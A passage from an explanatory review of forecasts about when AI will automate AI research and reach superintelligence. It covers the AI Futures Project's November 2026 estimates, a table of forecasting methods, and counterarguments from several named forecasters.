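The scenario's detailed predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But OpenAI's valuation lagged behind the prediction, and by mid-2026 China hadn't merged its AI projects into one, although the scenario had expected it to.

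Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure mostly reflects predictions such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level by the group's own estimate. This is a strong objection to the early grades, because a scenario can predict data centre construction correctly and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion. The evidence has since changed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, the acceleration it found in the autumn put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario.

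### The November 2026 forecast

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. Lifland and colleagues therefore combined the model with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
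| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion |
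| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration by November | February 2027 | Relies on runs the model had considered very unlikely |

Most of these methods use data from or about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be. The last method gives a later date when the runs must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because that implies slower growth than most of the selected runs have. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change the conclusion. They use the forecast, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, to argue for an industry-wide pause.

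It remains unclear why the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues tried changing its settings and structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The surprise concerned the part of the model they had revised most in December, the speed-up from AI before it automates everything. The correction for diminishing returns was sound, but the new model still predicted much less help from AI than METR found a year later.

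In the median selected run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. But the August update cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI has good taste only where it can check the answer, both results could be right, and the forecasting model would be too optimistic about open-ended research.

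### Where other forecasters disagree

Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a possibility. Since he thinks a SAR would quickly lead to TED-AI, he mainly disagrees with the group about when a SAR will arrive.

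Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay predicted a gradual takeoff, now gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have little chance of controlling. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast is close to the AI Futures Project's, since superintelligence is a harder milestone than TED-AI and his year ends about six weeks before 2028. It is also compatible with his 2018 view, which allowed for very fast progress after a period of visible acceleration.

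In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecasts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. He calls this superintelligence, and earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. Under the AI Futures Project's definitions, it is TED-AI, and superintelligence would come later.

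Patel notes that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics without showing much ability to ask important new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models and don't need a deep theory of why they work. His argument is a good reason to expect progress on well-defined experiments, but it is weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose research directions, which the AI Futures Project treats as a separate skill. He still holds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness at work.

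Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer interval. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that software improvements on a fixed supply of chips will cause an intelligence explosion within three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* shows that even some contributors to the scenario's forecasts expected its events to come much later. They thought that experiments lasting weeks, months or years would hold research back, and that AI would struggle to learn the context that human employees have.

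*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises economist-style objections about both the cause of the acceleration and what would follow it. METR did not rule out that extra computing power for experiments had contributed to the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to one model, if experimental computing grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

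Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, a figure that would explain most of the acceleration. Under the same model, a speed-up that large means a company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their staff to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. The comparison is useful but inexact, because OpenAI's survey covers a different company and measures the gain over an older AI rather than over no AI.

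The larger disagreement is about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that a SAR arrives in 2027 and a 50% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Since TED-AI could also do AI research, the forecaster must believe that if a SAR arrives in 2027, there is a 71% chance (0.5 ÷ 0.7) that TED-AI will follow by the end of that year. Tadepalli points out that METR's study contains no evidence about that step, because it measured only progress towards automating AI research. The AI Futures Project itself describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

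People who expect a long interval think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which will take time to collect. If learning how hospitals, courts and sales departments work takes two years, a SAR in mid-2027 can't become TED-AI before mid-2029, however quickly it improves its own software. Kokotajlo answers that automated researchers would soon overcome this by inventing AI that learns quickly from little experience. GPT-6 Astra learned simple games quickly on ARC-AGI-3, but no AI has yet shown that it can learn a profession that way.
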